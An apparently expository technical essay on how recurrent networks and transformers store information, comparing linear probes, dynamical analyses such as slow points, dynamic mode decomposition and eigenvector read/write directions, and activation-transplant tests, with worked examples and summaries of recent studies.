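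To test whether the irrelevant evidence reaches the part of the brain that makes the choice, the researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex. They regressed each neuron's activity on the motion, the colour, the context and the monkey's choice, and the regression weights gave a direction in the population's activity for each variable. Evidence about motion and colour appeared along these directions whether or not the monkey needed it, and the directions were similar in both contexts. A linear readout could recover both kinds of evidence, but this could not explain why only one affected the choice.

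The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the same task and searched it for slow points. In each context, the slow points formed a line from one choice to the other, and the network state's position along the line recorded the evidence so far. If a piece of evidence pushes the state by b, only r(ℓ·b) remains after the fast modes decay, where r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors for the line.

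Mante and colleagues called ℓ the selection vector. In the motion context, it had a large dot product with the push from motion evidence and a dot product near zero with the push from colour evidence. In the colour context, the reverse was true. The irrelevant evidence entered the network, where a regression could find it, but it faded without moving the state along the line.

Although the weights were the same in both contexts, the context input moved the state to a region where the units responded differently, which changed the Jacobian and its left eigenvectors.

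This explanation goes further than the regression because it predicts the effect of a push. However, the selection vector came from the artificial network, since nobody had the equations for the monkeys' neurons. The product ℓ·b could also depend on context if b changed instead of ℓ, so the regression was needed to argue that the evidence entered the recorded population in much the same way in both contexts.

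### Would a small change destroy the memory?

A line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and a trained network will almost never have one. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁).

Take w = 1, with both units active. The sum x₁ + x₂ settles at 1, while the difference x₁ − x₂ never changes, so the network can store any number between −1 and 1 in the difference. For other values of w, subtracting the two equations gives

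d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(1 − w)(x₁ − x₂).

The line attractor disappears if w changes by 2% in either direction. At w = 0.98, the stored number decays towards zero with a time constant of 50. At w = 1.02, it grows until one unit switches off, leaving two point attractors that can store only one bit.

Rings are just as fragile. When Ságodi and colleagues added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a six-neuron model of a fruit fly's sense of direction, the ring broke up into 2 to 12 separate fixed points. If continuous attractors are this delicate, they seem an odd way to explain noisy brains, or networks whose weights come from a random training process.

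The reply is that the memory may still work for as long as the task needs it. A time constant of 50 is plenty if the network has to hold the number for two time units. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to make this general. Suppose the continuous attractor is bounded and smooth, and states return to it much faster than they move along it. After a small enough change to the dynamics, a nearby surface of the same shape still attracts the state, and the state drifts slowly along it. If the fastest drift anywhere on this slow manifold is η, the average error after time t is at most

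t × η.

Conversely, they prove that a change to the dynamics no larger than η turns such a slow manifold into a true continuous attractor. The fastest drift therefore measures how far a network is from this ideal.

Sussillo and Barak had already seen something similar when they added random noise to the weights of their averaging network. The sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but the drift on it was faster. With noise of standard deviation 0.006, the network still had a mean squared error below 0.01.

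Ságodi and colleagues then trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (another gated type) to remember an angle. The trained networks had slow manifolds, usually a ring with several stable fixed points on it. Their error stayed within the bound at 256 steps, the length of the training task, but networks that had performed equally well until then could behave very differently afterwards. A state on the ring eventually drifts to the nearest stable point, so a network with more of these points ends up with smaller errors.

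The theory covers networks near a continuous attractor, so it doesn't require every good memory to take this form. Ságodi and colleagues note that solutions which pass a value forward through a chain of states fall outside their conditions. They also added noise to the hidden states during training, which encourages a network to correct disturbances and so favours the kind of solution they were looking for. The design of a network also affects the result. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), a network that scaled each unit's activity by the activity of the others learned a slow manifold with a fastest drift of only about 0.001 to 0.0001.

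Researchers looking for stored information should compare lifetimes with the length of the task. Whether an eigenvalue is exactly 1 hardly matters, but a claim that a network stores a value "indefinitely" needs testing on sequences much longer than those used in training.

### Working from recorded activity

Neuroscientists usually can't write down F, and researchers who have only saved activations may be unable to differentiate it. Both groups can instead estimate the dynamics from how the recorded states change.

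Dynamic mode decomposition, which Schmid (2010) introduced for fluid flows in *Dynamic mode decomposition of numerical and experimental data*, fits one matrix A so that

h(t+1) ≈ A h(t).

After subtracting the overall mean from the states, the least-squares solution is

A = [Σ h(t+1)h(t)ᵀ][Σ h(t)h(t)ᵀ]⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of A convert to lifetimes in the same way as those of a Jacobian. If there are more units than recorded steps, the second matrix has no inverse, so researchers usually fit A within the leading principal components. This assumes the memory is among the patterns with the most variance, which may be false.

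Time-lagged analysis looks for weighted sums of the units that predict their own later values. Let C(0) be the average of h(t)h(t)ᵀ and C(k) the average of h(t)h(t+k)ᵀ. The method solves

C(k)v = λC(0)v.

If the states follow h(t+1) = Ah(t) plus noise that is independent of the past, then C(k) = C(0)(Aᵀ)ᵏ. Substituting this in gives

(Aᵀ)ᵏv = λv,

so the solutions v include the left eigenvectors of A, and the lifetime is −k/ln|λ| steps. At a lag of one step, this is the same fit as dynamic mode decomposition. The result gives a quantity to read from the state, while C(0)v gives the pattern that carries it.

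Slow feature analysis, from Wiskott and Sejnowski's *Slow Feature Analysis* (2002), looks for the sum v·h that changes least from one step to the next. It fixes the variance of v·h at 1, since otherwise a sum that was always zero would win. The mean squared change is then

2 − 2vᵀC(1)v.

In its linear form, the method solves the lagged equation with C(1) replaced by the average of C(1) and its transpose. The original method can apply the same step to nonlinear functions of the recordings.

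A network can preserve information in values that change quickly. For example, if the values (a, b) of two units become (−b, a) at each step, the network loses no information and returns to its starting state after four steps. Dynamic mode decomposition finds eigenvalues of i and −i, both of magnitude 1, correctly indicating that the pattern lasts. But slow feature analysis, which relies on the assumption that what matters changes slowly, gives a score of zero at a lag of one step because, averaged over random starting values, each unit is uncorrelated with its own value one step later.

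All of these methods can mistake a persistent input for memory. Consider a single unit that copies its input and keeps nothing, so h(t+1) = x(t) and the Jacobian is zero. If each input is 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise, dynamic mode decomposition gives an eigenvalue of 0.95 and a lifetime of about 19 steps. The outside world is doing the remembering. Adding the inputs to the regression,

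h(t+1) ≈ A h(t) + B x(t),

correctly gives A = 0 and B = 1 here, provided that the researcher recorded the inputs.

Fitting one matrix to all the data also assumes that the dynamics are the same everywhere. If the T-maze agent stores left and right at separate point attractors, the pooled recordings contain a direction that barely changes within an episode, and the fit will give an eigenvalue near 1. The Jacobian at either attractor will not. Both results are correct, and together they suggest a discrete memory. (The researcher has to subtract one mean for all the episodes. Subtracting each episode's own mean would delete a cue that stays constant throughout.)

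### Memories that keep moving

The way a network represents a stored value can change from one time step to the next. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained networks to read eight symbols, output the sequence two, three or four times according to an instruction, and then emit a stop token. After the instruction the input was always zero, so any information about when to stop had to be in the hidden state.

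In the simple recurrent networks, the state followed a similar path during each copy of the same sequence. The centre of this path, the average state over a copy, shifted as the number of remaining copies fell. After making two of four copies, a network went through nearly the same states as one set to make two copies from the start. Centres with the same number of copies remaining were 0.109 times as far apart as centres whose remaining numbers differed by one.

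The centre may store the number of copies left while the path stores the position within a copy. But as Dräger points out, a single countdown of steps would produce the same pattern. Every sequence had eight symbols, so if n copies remain and the network is at position p, 8n − p steps are left. Sequences of different lengths could separate the two explanations.

Dräger then learned a transformation from states with n copies left to states with n − 1 left, and applied it between copies in new sequences. The networks stopped one copy early and got the whole output right in 94.4% of cases. Adding the same average shift to every state still worked in 72.8%. So the hidden state controls when the network stops, and much of the required change is the same for all sequences. The transformation acted on all 128 units, though, so its success doesn't show that the centre alone stores the count.

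The linear state-space models used a different mechanism. Their update split the state into 64 planes and, at each step, rotated each plane by a fixed angle and rescaled it. The difference in state between runs with different instructions also rotated. Its effects on the score of the stop token mostly cancelled out across the planes during copying, then added together near the end. When Dräger rotated this difference by a different random angle in each plane, the models stopped correctly in at most 4.7% of runs but still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly. Rotating every plane by the same angle left 27 to 32% of the stops correct. The timing therefore depended partly on the relative angles across planes. A method that looks for slowly changing signals could easily miss this.

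This difference did not have an especially long lifetime either. Over the last copy, it shrank to between 0.61 and 0.65 of its starting size, or by about 5 or 6% per step. In the simple recurrent networks, it grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 over the same period. In both cases, the difference only had to be large enough and point the right way when it was time to stop.

The hidden states of agents that act in an environment can also settle into loops. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mazes and video games, then had them attempt the same maze or level repeatedly without resetting the hidden state. Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state traced nearly the same closed loop on every attempt. The hidden state usually returned to this loop after a small disturbance, so the loop is a limit cycle.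 Recovery was much slower in two games with many moving opponents or prey, where the observations repeat less reliably.

The loop depends on the maze as well as the network. The agent repeats the same route, so it receives the same observations, which push its hidden state around the same loop. When the researchers fed one sequence of observations to a network from 100,000 random starting states, it settled into many different loops. Most of these loops produced actions that would not have led to those observations, so they could not have lasted in the real maze. A search of the network's update without its input would miss this dependence on the maze.

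Li and colleagues also tested whether the state on the loop contained useful information. A maze agent starting from an empty memory typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they started it with a hidden state from a loop it had already learned for that maze, it typically needed about 50. The improvement remained when they kept only the directions in the state that correlated most with the agent's routes and randomised the rest. It disappeared when they randomised those directions instead. This is good evidence that the state mattered, but they chose the directions by their correlation with behaviour, which is closer to fitting a probe than to finding what the update preserves.

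### Can the same approach work on a transformer?

The search for slow points doesn't apply directly to a transformer, because the cache grows with every token and so can never be a fixed point. A researcher can still look for regular movement in the activations from one token to the next.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tried this on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences from a process with four hidden states. At each step, the process emitted a symbol and moved to its next state with fixed probabilities. X divided the transformer's activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state, and counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another. The table gives the KL divergence between these frequencies and the true probabilities, where zero is a perfect match.

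| How much the symbols reveal about the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Less | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Very little | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. When the symbols revealed a lot, the untrained transformer did about as well as the trained one, probably because activations reflect the recent symbols even with random weights and therefore track changes in the process that generated the text. This is the problem of persistent inputs again, so dynamical methods need an untrained baseline just as probes do.

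X also replaced activations with ones from other sequences. In the middle case, replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the transformer's prediction by 0.072 more in KL divergence than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The clusters therefore mattered for the prediction, but as with Othello-GPT, the transformer may be recomputing the cluster at each token instead of carrying it forward.

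## The case for transplant tests

To say that a network stores a value in some part of its hidden state is to say that changing that part should change the network's later behaviour to match the new value. A probe can recover the T-maze cue from a hidden state that the agent never uses, and a pattern can last for fifty steps without affecting the turn at the end. A transplant tests the claim directly by copying that part of the state, halfway down the corridor, from a run with the cue "right" into a run with the cue "left" and checking whether the agent then turns right.

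### Copying the whole state or part of it

The donor run supplies the state h_donor, and the recipient run has the state h. A full-state transplant replaces h with h_donor.

To copy only part of the state, the researcher chooses a subspace and writes down k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix U, P = UUᵀ projects any state onto the subspace. The subspace transplant is

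h' = h + P(h_donor − h).

The new state has the donor's values inside the subspace and the recipient's values everywhere else. For a single direction u, the formula becomes h' = h + (u·h_donor − u·h)u. The complement transplant swaps everything except the subspace:

h' = h + (I − P)(h_donor − h).

Papers on language models usually call these operations activation patching or interchange interventions.

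A full-state transplant shows that the state is sufficient to determine the rest of the run, given the inputs. Because it copies every stored value at once, it reveals very little about where in the state a given value is stored. In a deterministic recurrent network, the next state depends only on the current state and the input, so a recipient given the donor's state and inputs must repeat the donor's run exactly. The test is still worth running because a failure means the researcher has missed part of the hidden state, such as an LSTM's cell vector.

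Transplanting a subspace can show more precisely where the cue is stored. If the cue is only in the subspace, copying the subspace changes the agent's turn and copying the complement doesn't. If both change the turn, the agent is also using information outside the subspace.

Failures are harder to interpret. Liao and Cao (2026) point out in *The Objective Decides* that a network may encode a quantity along several directions, so overwriting one leaves the other copies intact and the test underestimates how much the network uses the quantity. A network with point attractors can also undo a partial transplant. If the copied part doesn't move the state past the saddle between "left" and "right", the state falls back to "left".

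### What a test of storage needs

After the transplant, the donor and recipient should receive the same inputs. Otherwise the agent might turn right because of something it sees in the corridor. *Beyond Episodic AI* (2026) describes such a test on a network that stores associations in a recurrent memory field. The test kept the query fixed and changed only the field. The network gave the right answer 1.3 to 2.8% of the time with a field from an unrelated history, and 1.7 to 3.5% of the time with the field switched off. The network therefore needed the field from that particular episode. The result would be even stronger if the network gave the answers stored in the donor's field, because a low score shows only that the original memory is gone.

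The test also needs controls, since any large change to a hidden state may change behaviour.

- A donor with the same value as the recipient should leave the behaviour alone. If it doesn't, the transplant is copying something else that matters.
- A random donor, or random noise of the same size, shows how much disruption alone can do.
- The average state over many runs removes what is specific to one run while keeping typical levels of activity. For a cue with two values, though, the average may lie between them, where no run ever goes.
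- In a transformer, the researcher can repeat the transplant before the first layer. If it works there, the effect comes from the identity of the token and not from anything the network computed.

To test persistence, the researcher should insert the donor's value once and then let the network run. Reinserting it at every step would keep the value present even if the network could not store it.

The network should also update the new value correctly. Suppose a counting network has reached 3, and the researcher transplants a 7. After one more item, the count should be 8. An edit that only pushed the output towards "7" would fail this test. Dräger's edited networks came close to passing a similar test, since they stopped a copy early and still got the rest of the sequence right.

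### One change followed by twelve steps

The experiment in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) meets most of these requirements. Liu and Chen trained recurrent networks with a 192-number hidden state to predict the motion of two discs that could collide. They wanted to change one component of a disc's velocity inside the network, then have the network predict the new trajectory without further observations.

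Full-state transplants worked in all 1,536 tests on newly trained networks. To find a smaller subspace, the researchers then showed each network 1,024 pairs of situations that differed only in one velocity component, and recorded the difference in hidden state for each pair. A singular value decomposition gave the directions along which these differences were largest. These directions are estimates of write directions, because the state moves along them when only the velocity changes. A linear formula fitted to the same pairs converted any requested change in velocity into a distance along each direction, so new tests needed no donor state.

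Liu and Chen changed the state once, at the seventh step, and let the network run for twelve more steps. Four directions were enough, but one or two were not. In one set of tests the original trajectory included a collision, so the network had to compute from the edited velocity whether and how the discs would meet. This is a fairly demanding test of whether the network updates the new value correctly.

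| New network | Passed, no collision | Passed, collision in original trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network missed the required standard on trajectories without collisions. Random changes of the same size failed on all three networks.

However, the network did not keep the velocity in the four-dimensional subspace where Liu and Chen had written it. In a linear model they fitted to the network's steps, less than 3% of the subspace's influence on the next state remained inside the subspace, and the rest went into the other 188 dimensions. Writing a velocity with the directions and formulas fitted at the seventh step also worked at the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth.

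Another experiment was meant to change a disc's position. The edited networks passed the basic trajectory test at every size of change. Without controls this would have looked like a success, but networks with a random change or no change also passed. The shifts were small, so the unedited prediction was probably close enough to pass.

### Changing the next name but not the final answer

In work on language models, a "full-state" transplant often replaces a single activation at one token. This leaves most of the hidden state unchanged, because the cache still holds everything from the other tokens.

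Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, ran a transplant test on Qwen3.5-4B. The model solved puzzles with several candidate answers and wrote out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Researchers had used probes on such reasoning to argue that a model settles on its answer early. Han and colleagues suspected the probes might instead be detecting the candidate the model was about to name.

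They trained probes on the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. They identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%. (On a different model, with different questions and a different probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention, so this is not a general rule.)

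For the transplant, the researchers replaced the layer-20 activation from just before the model named one candidate, B, with the activation from just before it named another, C, in the same piece of reasoning.

| Replacement for the activation before B | Model named C next | Model named B next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Activation from before C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| Activation from a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
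| Activation from another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of the same size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

Activations from random positions are the most useful control here. Transplanting them stopped the model from naming B almost half the time, so the transplant can be quite disruptive, but it rarely made the model name C. The activation from before C therefore carried something specific to C. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to what anyone would expect, because the activation just before a name has to contain whatever the later layers need to produce it.

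The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the runs with a transplant, compared with 0.3% without one. Han and colleagues leave open whether the activation stores the final answer, because the experiment was exploratory and they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

A more basic problem is that the donor and recipient activations came from the same run, so they had the same final answer. If the activation stored that answer, the transplant would have replaced it with the same answer. A test for storage needs a donor from a run that ended in a different answer. The experiment does show that making the model name another candidate midway rarely changes its conclusion, possibly because the model can still use the puzzle and its earlier reasoning through the cache.

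A negative result also needs evidence that the method can change the variable. Han and colleagues had earlier tried to steer the same model by pushing its layer-20 activations in the direction that most increased a probe's score for another candidate. They first tested this as the model wrote its final answer, when a working method should have changed that answer. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

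### Where probes and interventions disagree

A probe can decode a variable perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the network's prediction when swapped between examples. Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state. A ridge probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They copied the component along the probe's direction from a donor example to another and measured whether the prediction moved with the donor's energy. The correlation was −0.01, and the effect was smaller than that of a random direction.

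The network did not need the energy, because its input already contained the pendulum's full position and velocity. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same frozen features to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The frozen-feature result is weaker evidence for this, because an output trained to extract the energy should respond to a direction that encodes it.

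A swap can also move the output just because the probe's direction overlaps with the directions that set the output. For the momentum of a spring or a wave, the correlation was −0.71, but momentum is a weighted sum of numbers that the network has to output anyway, which creates this overlap. Liao and Cao therefore treat the result as a confound, not as evidence that the network uses momentum.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares a probe's direction with everything outside it. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of the language model Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It detected some concepts far more often than others. A ridge regression on 500 concept vectors predicted these detection rates with an R² of 0.444 on held-out concepts. The researchers then split each vector into the part along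 a chosen direction and the rest, and swapped one of these parts with the matching part from a concept in the opposite group.

| Part exchanged | Often-detected concepts | Rarely detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 9.2% |
| Ridge direction | 49.6% | 17.9% |
| Everything outside the ridge direction | 31.6% | 36.0% |

The part outside the ridge direction had the larger effect in both groups, but this is less surprising because it covers 5,375 of the 5,376 dimensions. A comparison with another single direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, is more informative. Exchanging the component along that direction lowered detection of the first group from 66.1% to 39.0%, while exchanging everything else lowered it to 44.4%. This direction was therefore better for changing the behaviour than the one regression chose for predicting it. However, the researchers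 had injected these vectors; they were not values that the model had stored.

Larson's *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) reports the opposite disagreement, in which an intervention found a memory that probes had mostly missed. Larson trained a small network with two 64-by-64 matrix memories to remember 32 pairs of words. The network chose the right word from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed when filler lengthened the text before the query to 1,798 tokens.

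Setting the first matrix to zero just before the query reduced accuracy to 3.4%, 0.1% and 0.02% in three training runs, where chance is 3.1%. Doing the same to the second matrix left accuracy at 99.5% or higher. Two of the scores for the first matrix are far below chance, so the network was not guessing at random in those runs. It may have repeated the word in the query. Every word in this task is both a key and a value, so the network could give that answer, but it would always be wrong.

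Larson also multiplied each matrix by a query vector and trained ridge probes to recover the correct value from the result. For the first matrix, the average cosine similarity between the prediction and the value was 0.118, compared with 0.112 for a probe fitted to shuffled data. The similarity was at most 0.167 for the second matrix, but 0.894 just before the network's output layer.

Larson notes that the failure doesn't rule out other linear readouts. Aquino-Michaels had recovered pairs from similar memories by using the key vectors that wrote them, whereas Larson used vectors computed from the query. The zeroing experiment shows only that recall needs the first matrix, not that the matrix contains the pairs in a form of its own. A better test would be to copy in that matrix from an episode with different pairs and check whether the network then gives that episode's answers.

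### States that the network never visits

A subspace transplant combines parts of the states from two runs, and the result may be a state that no ordinary run reaches. Suppose a network stores an angle on a ring, with 0° at (1, 0) and 90° at (0, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from a donor at 0° into a recipient at 90° gives (1, 1), which is off the ring. If the update pulls the state straight back to the ring, it settles at 45°, which neither run had stored.

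Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that unnatural activations can switch on pathways the network never uses. A transplant may then seem to work for the wrong reason. Three units are enough to show how:

- Unit a copies the cue but has no connection to the action.
- Unit b is zero in every ordinary run but has a strong connection to the action.
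- Unit m copies the cue and normally determines the action.

Let the agent turn right when its score, m + 3b, is positive. The recipient's state (a, b, m) is (−1, 0, −1), for "left", and the donor's is (1, 0, 1), for "right". A transplant along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces (0, 1, −1), which scores 2, so the agent turns right. The complement transplant produces (0, −1, 1), which scores −2, so the agent still turns left. The agent normally takes its cue from m, but together the two results seem to show that the cue it uses lies along the transplanted direction.

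The researcher could catch the mistake by checking each unit, because b is zero in every ordinary run but 1 or −1 after the transplant. Transplanting a and b separately would also reveal it, since neither has any effect alone. Emneby and colleagues try to limit the risk by copying only values that the donor had along the chosen direction. This helps, but it would not prevent the mistake here, because the example meets that condition too.

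### Learning the subspace from transplants

Distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2024) chooses the subspace by how well its transplants work. The researcher starts with a random subspace and many pairs of donor and recipient runs. For each pair, they work out what the network should output if the recipient had the donor's value, make the transplant, and measure the error. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace to reduce this error while the network's weights stay frozen. The method needs no probe, but it can find directions like the one in the three-unit example, because they reduce the error just as well. Its results therefore need testing on new pairs and on states checked to be within the usual range.

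Emneby and colleagues judged probes by transplant tests. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts about people born in the twentieth century and recorded its activation at the last token of each name. They fitted an ordinary least-squares probe and a series of ridge probes for the birth year, then transplanted the activation's component along each probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's. The model output the decade of birth a few tokens later, so the transplanted value had to reach that later token through the key-value cache.

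| Direction | Squared error of the linear readout | Squared error in the decade after transplant | Angle from the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Best ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The transplant error without any intervention was also 13.7, so intervening along the least-squares direction had no effect, even though that direction had the best readout on the data used to fit it. Its prediction error rose to 0.38 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe, so an ordinary prediction test would have revealed the problem. Such a test would have missed it in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, where the least-squares probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the best ridge probe, but edits based on it had almost no effect.

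The cause is that least squares sets the weight along each principal direction of the activations to the covariance with the variable divided by the variance along that direction. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a very large weight from a tiny covariance, and a transplant along it copies only a tiny difference between donor and recipient. In Llama, the typical change along the least-squares direction was about 13 times smaller than along the ridge direction. Ridge regression reduces the weight on low-variance directions, but too large a penalty made the transplants worse again.

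This comparison slightly favours the ridge probes, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best transplant results. A researcher who chose it by prediction alone might have picked a worse direction. Even the best directions only about halved the error, which means much of what determines the decade was elsewhere or not linear.

No published study appears to have fitted both a regression probe and a dynamics-based estimate to the same network and compared transplants along each. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) covers part of the dynamical side. It studies networks that apply the same update repeatedly until they settle on a solution. In one of them, a slow mode reversed its sign at every step near the solution. To learn what slows the network down, the researchers halved or removed this mode during a run, then measured the effect on the rest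 of the state and on the settling time. They were not testing what the network remembers.

A fair comparison would have to use the dynamics correctly. The natural transplant for a slow mode measures the difference with the left eigenvector ℓ and makes the change along the right eigenvector r:

h' = h + r [ℓ·(h_donor − h)] / (ℓ·r).

In the two-unit network whose stored value is the sum of its units, ℓ = (1, 1) and r = (1, 0). Suppose the recipient has settled at (1, 0), with value 1, and the donor is at (2, 1), with value 3, but has not settled. The formula gives (3, 0), which has the right value and is already settled. An ordinary transplant along r alone gives (2, 0), which has the wrong value. An ordinary transplant along ℓ gives (2, 1), which has the right value but takes a few steps to settle. In a nonlinear network, that temporary disturbance could push the state somewhere else, so researchers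 would need to compare the transplants over many steps and not only at the next output.

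## Why a probe and the dynamics can pick out different directions

The weighted sum of activations that best predicts a variable may not be the one that the network's update preserves. A small example shows that the two can differ even when the probe and the dynamical analysis are both correct.

### A stored value and a leftover signal

Suppose an input sets a value s, which the network then keeps for ever. The same input also causes a temporary response f, which halves at every step. The first unit holds the sum of the two and the second holds only f:

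h = (s + f, f).

The update multiplies this state by the matrix

J = [[1, −0.5], [0, 0.5]].

The slow mode has an eigenvalue of 1. Its right eigenvector, r = (1, 0), is the write direction, because changing s alone changes only the first unit. Its left eigenvector, ℓ = (1, −1), is the read direction, because subtracting the second unit from the first leaves s. The temporary response has the pattern (1, 1) because it appears equally in both units.

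Without noise, unregularised regression also finds ℓ. If C is the covariance matrix of the recorded states, the least-squares weights w solve

C w = Cov(h, s).

Every recorded state satisfies s = ℓ·h, so the right side equals Cℓ. If C is invertible, then w = ℓ and the two methods agree.

C has an inverse as long as s and f are not perfectly correlated. If f always equalled s, every state would be a multiple of (2, 1), and any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 would predict s perfectly. The smallest such weights are (0.4, 0.2), which add the temporary response instead of subtracting it. More data of the same kind would not help, because this probe and ℓ would give the same output on every recorded state.

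Now let s and f each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when one input causes both. Add independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each recorded unit. The noise is only in the recording, so the network doesn't carry it forward. Then

C = [[3.7, 1.8], [1.8, 1.1]] and Cov(h, s) = (1.8, 0.8),

which gives w ≈ (0.65, −0.34). This is about 18 degrees from ℓ.

The probe's R² is 0.90, while using ℓ as the readout gives 0.80. Reading along ℓ removes f completely but adds the noise from both units, which gives an error variance of 0.2. The probe's weights are smaller, so they let in less noise. They also leave in some of f, which helps predict s because f is usually high when s is high. A researcher who compared the two readouts on held-out episodes of the same kind would rightly choose the probe for predicting s.

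If f becomes independent of s, with everything else unchanged, the probe's R² falls to 0.73. The R² for ℓ stays at 0.80.

This problem can also arise in artificial networks, even though researchers can record their activations almost exactly. Ridge regression adds its penalty to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, where the noise also appears. On noiseless states, a penalty of 0.1 per episode gives exactly the same weights as the noise does, (0.65, −0.34). Held-out accuracy would favour a smaller penalty in this two-unit example, but a researcher with few episodes and thousands of units may need a large one.

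A network's output layer is trained on the network's own data, and if f was a useful clue there, the output layer may have learned to rely on it too. The probe could then match what the action depends on better than ℓ does, even though the update doesn't preserve the probe's reading. Finding the conserved quantity therefore doesn't establish what the output layer reads.

### The same disagreement in a transplant

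Consider two runs with the same stored value but with f higher by 1 in the donor. The difference between their states is (1, 1). Copying the component along the probe's direction changes the recipient by

w [w·(1, 1)] / (w·w) ≈ (0.38, −0.20).

The stored value changes by ℓ·(0.38, −0.20) ≈ 0.58, when it should not have changed. Because the update preserves ℓ·h, this error is permanent, even though the signal that caused it would have faded. The transplant that measures the difference along ℓ and writes it along r changes the stored value by ℓ·(1, 1) = 0.

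The probe's direction also gives the wrong result when the stored values differ. If s is higher by 1 in the donor and f is the same, the transplant raises s by 1.20 instead of 1. If f is also higher by 0.8, as it would be on average, the transplant raises s by 1.66. An experiment on a two-way cue could miss this overshoot, because the agent would still turn the donor's way.

So far ℓ has come from the exact update matrix, which a researcher may not have. Estimating ℓ from the noisy recordings by dynamic mode decomposition gives a worse result than the probe. This method fits one matrix to the change from the first step to the second. Because of the noise, the fitted matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.75 instead of 1, so a permanent memory appears to fade by a quarter per step. The corresponding left eigenvector is (1, −0.13), which is 38 degrees from ℓ.

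Three recorded steps are enough to correct this. Noise at different steps is independent, so it disappears from covariances between steps, and

Cov(h(2), h(0)) [Cov(h(1), h(0))]⁻¹ = J.

The correction works because the noise is only in the recording. Noise that entered the network would carry over from step to step and could change the stored value.

### Weights and activity patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when interpreting the weights of brain decoders. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with the same structure as the two-unit network. One sensor measures a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other measures only the heartbeat. The best decoder has weights (1, −1), so the second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second sensor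 doesn't measure the brain signal. A surgeon who used these weights to locate the signal's source could operate in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish these weights from an activity pattern, which gives the amount by which each sensor changes with the decoded signal. To derive it, write ŝ = w·h for the decoder's output and look for a vector a such that

h = a ŝ + e,

where the remainder e is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives

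a = Cov(h, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = C w / (wᵀC w).

For least-squares regression, C w = Cov(h, s), so the pattern is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the variable. If s has only two values, the pattern is also parallel to the difference between the average states for those values. The weights and the pattern are parallel only if C w is a multiple of w. This holds, for instance, when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which would be unusual in a real recording.

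Haufe and colleagues compared weights and patterns on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern of the signal. The reconstructed patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The weights correlated with it at 0.44 without regularisation and at most 0.76 with regularisation. The weights also varied more from dataset to dataset, because they depended on the noise.

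Image classifiers show a similar difference. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted features such as a timestamp into images and measured how a network's activations changed. The pattern was closer to the measured change than the probe's weights were, at all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets. The weights were better at separating images with the feature from those without it.

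It is tempting to conclude that weights estimate the read direction and patterns the write direction. In the two-unit network, however, the pattern per unit of s is

Cov(h, s) / Var(s) = (1.8, 0.8),

which is 24 degrees from r. It equals r + 0.8 × (1, 1), because the temporary response rises by 0.8 on average for each unit of s. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation: a pattern for one brain process will usually include the channels of other processes correlated with it. Their simulated signal and distractor were independent, so their test did not include this difficulty.

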